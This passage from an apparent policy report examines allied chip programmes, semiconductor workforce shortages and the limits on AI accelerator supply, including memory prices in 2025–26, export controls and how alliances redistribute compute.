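The US-Japan university partnership UPWARDS is much smaller. Governments and companies launched it at the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, and it links six American universities with five Japanese ones. The US National Science Foundation gave $10 million to the American universities, while the memory maker Micron and the equipment maker Tokyo Electron gave $20 million to all 11, according to the University of Washington's *UW leads international group in semiconductor research and workforce development* (2024). If the universities split both sums equally, each American university would get about $3.5 million.

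To avoid disputes over ownership, the partners choose joint research that should not lead to valuable patents or trade secrets. RIT, one of the American universities, describes this research as "non-IP". This approach makes it easy for students and professors to cooperate, but it also makes the research unlikely to give anyone a new process.

The University of Washington's *UPWARDS for the Future Network 2025–26 Year 3 Summary* (2026) counts more than 300 direct student participants. They include six graduate students with full fellowships, 11 students who attended a week-long summer course, and four undergraduates who went to Japan. Another 72 students, in an electronics class, designed images and made them on silicon wafers during two short cleanroom visits per term. The university does not report how many participants went on to work in chipmaking. It may be too early to tell because many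 are still studying, but Micron and Tokyo Electron will want to know whether their gifts are producing recruits.

UPWARDS is still active. Hiroshima University's *UPWARDS for the Future* reports that the university sent 14 students to Purdue in the 2025 academic year. Kyushu University's *UPWARDS* reports that the partners held their seventh meeting in November 2026. Company gifts may have helped the partnership survive the change of US administration, since a new government cannot cancel them.

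The International Technology Security and Innovation (ITSI) Fund depends on the US government alone. The CHIPS Act gave the State Department $500 million for it over five years. *State Department Rolls Out Plans for CHIPS Act Fund* (Thomas, 2023) describes plans to find new sources of minerals and make supply chains more resilient. Part of the money supports chip packaging and testing abroad. In February 2024 the department awarded Arizona State University $13.8 million for this work (Arizona State University, *Department of State and ASU announce new initiative*, 2024). The two-year project covered the Philippines, Costa Rica, Mexico, Panama, Indonesia and Vietnam, according to the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld, and combined training with advice on regulation.

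In Vietnam, the university and the department planned to train more than 4,000 engineers in packaging and testing in 2025 (Fulton Schools' *Vietnam primed to welcome global semiconductor, AI firms*). An equal share of the $13.8 million would give Vietnam $2.3 million, or about $575 per engineer. Unless someone else contributed, that would pay for a short course rather than a year of practical work. The 4,000 figure is also a planned number and does not show how many engineers found jobs.

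The State Department's planned $250 million Pax Silica fund would support minerals, infrastructure and manufacturing, according to ANI's *US State Department Launches New USD 250 Million Pax Silica Fund*. Its announced aims do not include training.

### Two initiatives from 2026

In September 2026 the Netherlands and Singapore strengthened a chip partnership that dated from May 2025. Singapore's chip industry association signed a new memorandum with the development agency of North Brabant, the Dutch province that is home to ASML. According to IO+'s *Netherlands and Singapore strengthen semiconductor partnership* (2026), they set up a working group and will match Dutch manufacturers with suppliers in Singapore. The agreement is modest, but the Dutch equipment maker BESI is already working with a Singaporean research institute on advanced packaging, a technology in short supply.

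The Taiwan-Japan initiative is still mostly an idea. Chuang (2026) reported in *Taiwan-Japan semiconductor ties go beyond supply chain partnerships* that Taiwan's former economy minister Kuo Jyh-huei said in August that cooperation would expand from supply chains to joint innovation and training. As a former minister, Kuo cannot commit the government to this. TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, is better evidence of what the two sides can do together.

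| Programme | Money | Length | Who owns the results | Furthest result so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US-EU research on PFAS | None announced | Open-ended | Not settled | A plan to look for projects |
| EU-South Korea projects | About €12 million | 3 years | In the EU, the partner that invents them | Laboratory research |
| EU pilot lines | €3.7 billion | Several years | Depends on the project | Lines starting up |
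| US technology center | Up to $7.4 billion, cancelled | 7 months under the main agreement | Not settled | About 200 members |
| Rapidus with IBM and imec | $15 billion in Japanese state support | Since 2022 | Rapidus uses IBM's process under contract | Working transistors |
| UPWARDS | $30 million | Since 2023 | Research avoids valuable inventions | More than 300 students a year at one university |
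| ITSI packaging project | $13.8 million | 2 years | Mainly training | A target of 4,000 engineers in Vietnam |
| Netherlands-Singapore | Set by each company | Since 2025 | Set by each contract | Joint packaging research |

### How many workers are missing?

The best-known estimate of the US shortage is 67,000 workers by 2030, from a 2023 study by the Semiconductor Industry Association and the consultancy Oxford Economics. They expected the industry's workforce to grow from about 345,000 to 460,000, adding 115,000 jobs. They estimated how many of those jobs new graduates would fill if people kept completing the relevant courses at the current rate, and counted the rest as the shortfall. About 26,000 of the missing workers would be technicians, and most of the others would be engineers.

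The calculation assumes that companies will build what they had announced, but several have since delayed or dropped projects. Intel cut tens of thousands of jobs in 2024 and 2025. The calculation also makes little allowance for changes in wages. If chipmakers paid more, some software engineers would work on chips instead, and the gap would shrink. The association's members benefit from a large estimate of the gap because they want public money for training and easier visas for foreign graduates.

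In 2024 the consultancy McKinsey, which advises chip companies, estimated that the United States would be short 59,000 to 146,000 engineers and technicians by 2029. A range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure would, but this one is too wide to help a college decide how many places to add. Japan's electronics industry association said in 2022 that eight large companies would need about 35,000 more engineers over ten years. That figure does not measure a shortage, because it leaves out how many people would apply.

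These studies are probably right that demand for workers will grow, because new fabs need many more people. But a national total can hide the main difficulty, which is finding people with the right skills in the right places. A laid-off chip designer in Oregon cannot install etching machines in Arizona, and a region with plenty of graduates can still lack people who have started up a fab.

### Staffing in Arizona and Kumamoto

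In July 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said that production at the company's first fab in Phoenix would slip from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough workers experienced in installing equipment in a chip plant. TSMC brought in technicians from Taiwan. Local building unions objected, saying that Americans could do the work, and in December 2023 the two sides reached an agreement that included more local training.

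TSMC's Arizona fab began production in the last quarter of 2024, making up most of the expected delay. The company had sent hundreds of American recruits to Taiwan for a year or more of training, and in mid-2024 about half of its 2,200 employees in Arizona came from Taiwan. TSMC later said the fab's share of usable chips was comparable to that of its plants in Taiwan. Experienced staff were probably a large part of the reason, though TSMC was also using a process it had already perfected in Taiwan.

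TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto took 32 months from the start of construction in April 2022 to the start of production in December 2024, compared with about 43 months in Arizona. The planned staff of 1,700 included around 300 people on loan from TSMC and 200 from Sony, a partner in the plant. Sony already ran a fab nearby, so the region had experienced workers and suppliers.

Staffing explains only part of the difference. The Kumamoto plant makes mature chips, which need fewer steps and simpler equipment than the 4-nanometre chips made in Arizona. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has also blamed slow American permits. Still, both plants opened with many workers who had done the job before, and TSMC itself moved or trained the people it needed most. International university programmes played little part, since UPWARDS began only in 2023.

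### Competition for the same people

Allies that train workers together also compete to hire them. The Kumamoto plant offered new graduates ¥280,000 a month, well above the usual local rate, and nearby manufacturers complained that they could not match it. Rapidus and Micron's Hiroshima plant need engineers with similar skills. Every experienced engineer TSMC sends to Phoenix or Dresden leaves it with one fewer in Taiwan. Governments increase this competition when they subsidise several fabs at once, because the fabs all need their most experienced people during the same few years.

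Supporters of joint training reply that it increases the number of engineers. If two fabs need 1,000 engineers each and only 1,500 are available, higher pay can only move the shortage of 500 from one fab to the other, at least until it attracts people from other industries, while training 500 more engineers would end the shortage. Saxony, the German state around Dresden, has been sending students to Taiwan for several months of classes and practical training with TSMC, which should give the new plant some recruits who were not hired away from other fabs.

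The reply is convincing for technicians and new graduates, but less so for experienced staff. If a new fab employs 900 engineers and needs one experienced engineer for every two beginners, it must find 300 who have already worked in a fab. No course can supply them, so the fab has to borrow or poach them, and the beginners will need several years before they can train others. Opening allied fabs a year or two apart would help, because engineers who have started up one plant could move on to the next. Governments already tell each other which fabs they subsidise, so they have most of the information they would need to plan this.

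## How allied cooperation affects the supply of AI compute

New plants and trained engineers matter most where chips are scarcest. Since 2025, the scarcest chips have been those for compute, the processing capacity available for training and running AI models. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI accelerators, said in its August *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that customers' forecasts pointed to demand doubling in its next financial year. It expected to grow by only about 70% because it could not get enough components. On those figures, about 15% of demand would go unmet, and Nvidia expected supply to limit its growth at least until January 2028.

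Cooperation among allies can change where companies build new capacity, who may buy chips, and who gets them first in a shortage. How much this adds to the world's compute depends on which component is short.

### What limits the number of accelerators

A shortage of leading-edge logic chips, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), advanced packaging or data centres with enough electricity can delay accelerators. The supply of logic chips depends on how many wafers the fab processes and on its yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. Epoch AI, an American research group, estimates that the fab finishes the logic chips about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships, and that packaging, which can't start until the memory has arrived, takes place about eight weeks before shipping.

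Every accelerator needs all of these, so total output equals the smallest of the limits. The table shows a hypothetical month. Its figures are invented except the one for power, which is based on Nvidia's estimate that a 4.25-gigawatt site could run about 1.5 million of its processors, or about 2.8 kilowatts per processor.

| Input | Supply in the month | Needed per accelerator | Accelerators possible |
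| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading-edge wafers | 40,000 wafers with 60 large chips each, 70% of them working | 2 chips | 840,000 |
| Advanced packaging | 50,000 wafers with room for 15 packages each | 1 package | 750,000 |
| Power in new data centres | 1,960 megawatts | 2.8 kilowatts | 700,000 |
| HBM | 4.8 million stacks | 8 stacks | 600,000 |

Memory is the tightest limit, so the industry makes 600,000 accelerators. If a government pays for a fab that adds 25% more wafers, there will be enough logic chips for 1,050,000 accelerators, but output will stay at 600,000 and the extra chips will sit in storage. Raising the yield from 70% to 80% doesn't increase output either. Adding 10% more high-bandwidth memory raises output to 660,000, but adding 25% more raises it only to 700,000, because power then becomes the limit.

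Designers could adapt somewhat by using six stacks per accelerator instead of eight. The same memory would then be enough for 800,000 accelerators, and power would again limit output to 700,000. But each accelerator would hold a smaller part of a model, and designers have been adding memory, not removing it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as its older H200.

The bottleneck in AI chip production has moved several times. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), it was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, when four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took nearly all of TSMC's output of CoWoS, the packaging method that most accelerators use. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the bottleneck during 2025. Leading-edge logic was easier for the four designers to get because they used only about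 11% of the supply and could outbid phone and laptop makers.

That cushion is shrinking as all the main accelerator families move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2026. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that AI would take just under 60% of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. It ranked these wafers as possibly the biggest constraint, with memory next, whereas Epoch AI put memory first. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because companies tend to expand the different steps together, so several limits end up close to one another. TSMC, for example, has no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it cannot make.

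| Input | Main suppliers | Capacity in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-nanometre wafers | TSMC | Target of 165,000 wafers a month, fully used |
| CoWoS and similar packaging | TSMC, with ASE's subsidiary SPIL and Amkor | 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month at TSMC, plus 50,000 to 60,000 from partners |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Sold out; capacity figures vary too much between sources to give one |
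| Sites and power | Utilities and data centre builders | Buyers secure them two to three years ahead |

The wafer target comes from Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market research firm IDC. The packaging estimates come from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026), which cites Taiwanese press reports that supply would fall only 10% short of demand by the end of the year. TSMC could package at most about 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, so a determined supplier can remove a bottleneck in two or three years if the production step does not need a new fab.

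Opinions differ on how soon power will become the tightest limit. In January, TSMC's C.C. Wei said that cloud companies had planned their electricity supply five or six years earlier and saw TSMC's silicon as the bottleneck, the newsletter Stratechery reported. By August, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was stressing that customers had to secure land, power and buildings years in advance. Both could be right, because the large cloud companies planned early and newer firms did not.

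### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

Memory makers lost billions of dollars in a slump in 2023 and cut output and investment. When demand from AI data centres rose sharply, they had little empty cleanroom space for more machines. A new memory fab costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes several years to open, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*.

HBM also takes up more wafer area than ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues estimate that it needs about three times as much to store the same amount of data, and that the ratio is approaching four with the newest generation. Suppose a maker has 100 wafers that could each hold three units of ordinary DRAM. Moving ten of them to HBM cuts ordinary output from 300 units to 270 and adds only ten units of HBM, so the maker's total memory output falls by nearly 7%.

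Servers also need ordinary DRAM, which further strained supply. Each central processor in Nvidia's newest server racks has three times as much of it as in the previous generation. In October 2025, OpenAI reached agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, which CSIS equates to about 40% of world output. OpenAI may never take that much, but other buyers could see how little might be left.

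Prices rose first on the spot market, where buyers pay for immediate delivery. A standard 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, the kind in new laptops, went from about $7 in September 2025 to more than $25 in early December. Contract prices, which large buyers negotiate every quarter, then nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026 and rose another 58% to 63% in the next three, according to James in *Chip industry update, Q2 2026*. They roughly tripled in half a year. Micron was quoting lead times of about 52 weeks for an older type of DRAM and would sell it only to customers with an allocation.

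Most of the increase in DRAM spending went to higher prices rather than more memory. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites the market researcher Counterpoint, which found that DRAM makers' revenue in the third quarter of 2026 rose 369% from a year earlier to nearly $200 billion, while shipments grew by only about 4%. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times what it had been a year earlier (4.69 / 1.04). Part of that increase reflects a shift towards expensive HBM, but with shipments almost flat, buyers were mainly bidding against one another.

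Memory price rises have since slowed. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that TrendForce, a Taiwanese market researcher, forecast contract price rises of 10% to 15% for ordinary DRAM and 15% to 20% for NAND flash in the last quarter of 2026. For 2027, TrendForce expects smaller rises each quarter, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Compounded, they would make DRAM 8% to 31% more expensive at the end of 2027 than at the start. TrendForce also expects the newest HBM to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit that year. At that price, the 288 gigabytes on one accelerator would cost about $6,900 to $12,700.

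Buyers may still struggle to get memory even when prices rise more slowly. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. Total production is very unlikely to fall that far, since the fabs are running. The figure more plausibly describes the drop in supply left for buyers without long-term agreements. Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, reported a month earlier that such agreements were set to worsen the imbalance in 2027.

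### Who goes without

Data centres will use about 70% of the world's memory in 2026, according to CSIS. IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of capacity. The two figures measure different things, because data centre operators can also buy memory that nobody reserved.

Phone and computer makers get the memory that is left. IDC forecast that the average smartphone would cost about 29% more in 2026 and that shipments of both phones and PCs would fall by about 14%, Android Authority reported in December 2026. Micron had already announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand. According to 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, PC makers kept buying memory actively in the autumn despite expecting weak sales, because they feared that supply would be even tighter in 2027.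 This is rational for each PC maker but makes the shortage worse for all, as in the rationing game.

Falling sales of consumer devices release little memory for AI. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 10% cut in shipments of these devices would free about 3% of the world's DRAM. A 25% cut would free 7%, which is nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand measured in bits. But HBM needs three times the wafer area per bit, so the same wafers would meet only about a quarter of that demand. The effect on logic chips is larger. If phone makers gave up a quarter of their 3-nanometre wafers, TSMC could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, provided there was enough memory for them.

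Car, medical device and telecoms companies are also losing out as the leading makers phase out older types of memory. Chinese memory makers are filling part of the gap. *China is poised to gain as global memory makers pivot*, a comment from MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, warns that European industry could come to depend on Chinese suppliers.

Smaller AI developers seldom buy memory directly. They rent accelerators, so in a shortage they face higher rents and full data centres. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues asked every specialist cloud company they knew for a small cluster and found everything taken, while rental prices were rising even for chips almost two generations old. Some customers have since been notified of price increases above 15% for AI servers, according to Futurum's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027*. A large cloud company can spread such an increase over many products,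 but a start-up that spends most of its money on compute has to run fewer experiments.

High memory prices affect even the largest buyers. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory will take up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total capital spending rises by half. If so, their spending on everything else (processors, buildings, power equipment) would fall by about 9%. The 68% figure is probably too high, because such a fall is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's expected growth, even though part of what Nvidia charges is for memory.

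### Who saw it coming

Private analysts disagreed, though some gave useful warning. SK Hynix said in May 2024 that it had sold almost all its HBM for 2025. That September, Morgan Stanley's analysts predicted an oversupply of HBM in 2025 and a downturn in ordinary DRAM. In the second half of 2025, a few months before contract prices rose sharply, SemiAnalysis was describing the shift of memory from consumer goods to AI. An official reading both sets of forecasts in late 2024 would have had no obvious way to choose between them.

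There is no public sign that any allied early warning mechanism issued an alert about memory chips. In June 2026, when memory prices had been soaring for more than half a year, the European Commission wrote that the EU still lacked sufficiently developed tools to anticipate disruptions in time. That month, a coalition of American trade associations urged the US administration to address the shortage, which was already hurting companies they represented, including carmakers, telecoms providers, medical device makers and retailers.

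The chip industry responded within weeks. SiliconANGLE's *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions* (2026) describes a letter from the trade association SEMI to four cabinet members. According to The Next Web's *The chip industry has a warning for Trump* (2026), SEMI argued that government intervention in prices or capacity would worsen the shortage. It asked instead for long-term supply deals, tax breaks, and consumer tax credits to offset higher phone and laptop prices. SEMI's members profit from high prices, so its arguments call for caution, but its central point is right because a price cap would not create cleanroom space. An order to reserve memory for hospitals could still protect them while taking little from AI companies, because hospitals need so little of it.

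A better warning system would have had to give notice years in advance. To have extra memory in 2026, companies would have needed to start building in 2022 or 2023, when they were losing money on the memory they already made. No chipmaker would have done that because of a government forecast unless someone had also promised to buy the output.

### Where companies build new capacity

Governments have focused mostly on changing where chips come from. Under a January 2026 trade agreement between the United States and Taiwan, Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit for them. The Stimson Center explains that Taiwanese companies can avoid certain American tariffs only if they invest enough in production in the United States.

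The Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term in January 2029. Taiwan's government has said it would be impossible to move 40% of Taiwan's capacity to the United States. Meeting the American goal would not require moving that much, but the goal still looks out of reach. About 90% of the most advanced logic chips come from Taiwan. At the start of 2026, TSMC had one of its six planned Arizona fabs running, and the next is not due to start volume production until 2027.

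South Korean and Japanese companies are also helping to expand the supply of AI compute in the United States. Samsung has won work on two generations of Tesla's AI chips, which it is due to make in Texas, and SK Hynix plans to package HBM in Indiana from 2028. SoftBank's energy company is developing a 4.25-gigawatt site in Ohio (the source of the power figure in the table above), where OpenAI will use Nvidia's processors.

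For now, these projects do more to secure the supply of compute than to increase it. The first accelerator wafers from Arizona went back to Taiwan for packaging, so a blockade of the island would have stopped them too. As long as memory is the tightest limit, a logic fab in Arizona adds no accelerators, like the hypothetical fab in the worked example. SK Hynix's plant will package memory but depend on wafers from South Korea. Of the investments described here, new DRAM fabs would help most, and buyers recognize this. According to Epoch AI, major customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's production lines and even the lithography machines inside them.

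Europe is the furthest from making its own leading-edge chips, and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips below 5 nanometres. The European Commission wants a plant that combines leading-edge production with advanced packaging, but pilot production there might not begin until sometime between 2030 and 2033.

### Who may buy

Export controls are the most forceful form of allied cooperation on compute because, unlike the agreements on early warning, they are binding and companies can face prosecution for breaking them. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Its rules also cover foreign goods made with American technology, so they apply to companies in Taiwan and South Korea. The Netherlands had already stopped ASML from sending its most advanced lithography machines to China, and in 2023 it began requiring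 licences for some older ones. Japan placed controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment the same year.

In December 2024 the United States extended the controls to HBM. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million stacks to Chinese customers that month, many of them presumably to buyers stocking up before the rule took effect. After the Chinese market closed, the four American designers' share of the world's HBM jumped, which Epoch AI attributes to both the loss of Chinese demand and rapid growth in American demand. The control therefore moved memory from Chinese accelerators to American ones without increasing the total supply.

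Washington relaxed one part of the system in December 2025, when it allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, by then an older model, to approved Chinese customers. The Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, interprets this as a policy of letting China buy a generation of chips once American companies have something better, with the revenue helping to pay for the next generation. It estimates that Washington now seeks a lead of 6 to 18 months, down from four to five years early in the Biden presidency. Sales have been small. Nvidia said that H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of its data centre revenue, or under $900 million, in the quarter to July 2026, and it left China out of its forecasts.

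Chinese companies also rented chips abroad. Export controls on chips don't prevent a laboratory in Beijing from sending data to a processor in Malaysia and getting the results back. A US rule to address this took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Part of the burden falls on partner countries, because the data centres are in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, and Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica.

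The Gulf states have had to negotiate for access to American AI chips. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. At 2.8 kilowatts each, 35,000 chips would use about 100 megawatts, or 2% of the planned campus's capacity. Washington can therefore use licences to control how quickly the Gulf's data centres receive chips. The Elcano Royal Institute argues that the Emirates took clear steps away from Chinese technology in return for a place in the American system.

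### How far behind China is

China's compute gap has several parts, so no single number describes it well. The Elcano Royal Institute's figure of 6 to 18 months measures how far Chinese chips trail American ones in design, but not the gap in quantity. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Comparing two sites does not give the ratio between the two countries' total capacity, because China could have many medium-sized data centres.

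Chips rented overseas have made the gap smaller than it appears from counting only hardware inside China, so the November rule could matter more than the H200 decision. The Business Times reported that Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI laboratory, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips. The estimate comes from unnamed sources, and Moonshot has reasons to exaggerate the harm to discourage further controls and to understate it to reassure investors.

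Chinese laboratories have a domestic alternative for some of their work. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's latest processors were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models. Switching hardware is easier for running a finished model than for training one, so this is weaker evidence about China's ability to develop the next generation of models. Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory, which it can no longer buy freely from South Korea, so its processor output may depend on how quickly Chinese memory makers learn to produce it.

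### Who is served first

In the shortage of 2025 and 2026, contracts largely determined who got supply. Nvidia's commitments to buy from its suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter of 2026, mainly for memory, according to Futurum. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported commitments of $390 billion in November, apparently measured the same way. Nvidia had also booked more than half of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output for 2026, according to a DigiTimes report cited in Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*.

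Such contracts can lead suppliers to add capacity, as well as reserve what already exists. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of the small boards that sit beneath packaged chips, would expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its current level. Production will begin in the second half of 2027 and reach the target a year later. Kinsus can borrow and build because it knows who will buy the boards. The practice is spreading further up the supply chain. Micron and GlobalWafers, a Taiwanese maker of blank silicon wafers, said in July they intended to sign a long-term agreement, according to Focus Taiwan's *GlobalWafers, Micron reach consensus on long-term partnership deal* (2026).

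Long-term contracts also discourage the inflated orders of the rationing game. A buyer that has promised to pay, or has paid in advance, gives its supplier more reliable information about what it needs. In August, Nvidia went further and published its first sales forecast for the whole of its next financial year. Huang said he wanted customers, investors and suppliers to have the same information. The forecast was arguably a better early warning than any government issued that year, although it also served to reassure investors.

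Long-term contracts have the drawback of favouring whoever can commit the most money earliest. Sellers can also regret signing them. 蘇 reports that some memory makers agreed to price bands in their contracts and now earn less on server memory than they would at market prices. They may bargain harder next time.

| What decides who gets chips | Who benefits | Does it add supply? | Role in the memory shortage |
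| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-term contracts and prepayments | Buyers that commit the most money earliest | Yes, after one to three years or more | Decided most allocations |
| Export controls | Buyers outside China | No | Moved HBM to American designers |
| Priority-rated orders in the EU | Critical sectors in Europe | No | None, since the plants concerned do not make this memory |
| Membership of an alliance | Allies, if governments choose to favour them | Only if it brings investment | No public sign that it affected who got memory |

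The Elcano Royal Institute expects membership in Pax Silica to matter more in an emergency. It reads Pax Silica as meaning that when supply is disrupted, "priority will go to allies, not to clients", where clients are countries that only buy American technology. The declaration contains no such rule. The memory shortage shows that nationality can matter little. American carmakers and device makers had to plead with their own government for memory, while American cloud companies, which had larger contracts, kept receiving it. This does not refute the institute's prediction, because the shortage was not a sudden disruption.

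Suppliers' home countries may get somewhat better access to AI compute. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to provide more than 260,000 processors to South Korea's government and companies, including Samsung and the group that owns SK Hynix. Nvidia depends on Samsung and SK Hynix for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A customer that makes a scarce component is in a good position to ask for finished accelerators, though Nvidia did not describe the plan as an exchange.

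### Do alliances secure compute or move it around?

The Stimson Center argues that American designers and Taiwanese fabs need each other, and that investing together will give the United States a stronger interest in Taiwan's security. Nvidia's sales are some evidence that partners benefit too. Its business with governments and regional cloud companies outside the United States more than tripled in a year, and it listed 35 new supercomputers in Europe and a national AI project in Japan. But Nvidia's sales at least doubled in almost every market over the same period, so these countries may have gained no more than they would have without an alliance.

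A less flattering account, close to the Elcano Royal Institute's, is that the alliances mainly direct compute towards the United States and let Washington set the terms on which others get the rest. This fits the component figures well. In 2025 four American companies used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value, made mostly in South Korea, and more than 90% of CoWoS packaging capacity, nearly all of it in Taiwan. These figures overstate how much of the computing happens in America, since many of the finished accelerators go to data centres abroad, but not how much of it the US government can license, restrict or cut off.

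Critics also point to cost and retaliation. The Stimson Center reports that tariffs and pressure to move production have reduced Taiwanese people's trust in the United States. China responded to earlier controls by restricting gallium and germanium exports, and the Nexperia dispute began within days of a new American rule. Membership in Pax Silica also doesn't protect a country's supplies from war. Qatar, a member, produces about a third of the world's helium, which fabs need, and had to stop production during the war in Iran in spring 2026.

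The worked example suggests that redistribution best describes the effect of allied cooperation in 2025 and 2026. As long as memory caps the number of accelerators, export controls, licences and favoured access can only change who gets them. That could change towards the end of the decade, when new memory fabs, packaging plants and power stations open, because a larger supply can serve allies without taking chips from anyone else. Customers' spending drives most of that expansion, and governments influence its location more than its size.

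### Counting AI chips from supply data

The information that would help officials foresee a shortage could also help them estimate how much AI compute exists. Epoch AI already makes such estimates. It starts with the number of accelerators each designer appears to have sold and works out how many wafers, packages and memory stacks those accelerators required. It then dates those needs earlier by the number of weeks each production step takes, and compares the result with total supply.

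The calculation also works in reverse, from wafers to accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that the world had between 580,000 and 625,000 CoWoS wafers available for accelerators made in 2025. If each yielded 15 to 20 packages, companies could have made between 9 million and 12.5 million accelerators, so a claim of 20 million would be wrong. A government that knew the true packaging output could check exporters' declarations in the same way.

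Epoch AI's estimates are considerably uncertain because it infers the designers' sales from their revenue and has to assume prices and yields. Its method also counts chips when factories make them and cannot track where they end up, so it would not detect a smuggled server or a processor rented to a forbidden customer. Epoch AI offers its figures to researchers and policymakers as a description of the market and does not propose using them for enforcement. If governments used them that way, chipmakers might become less willing to report shortages, as they might when officials also use chipmakers' data to watch for surpluses.
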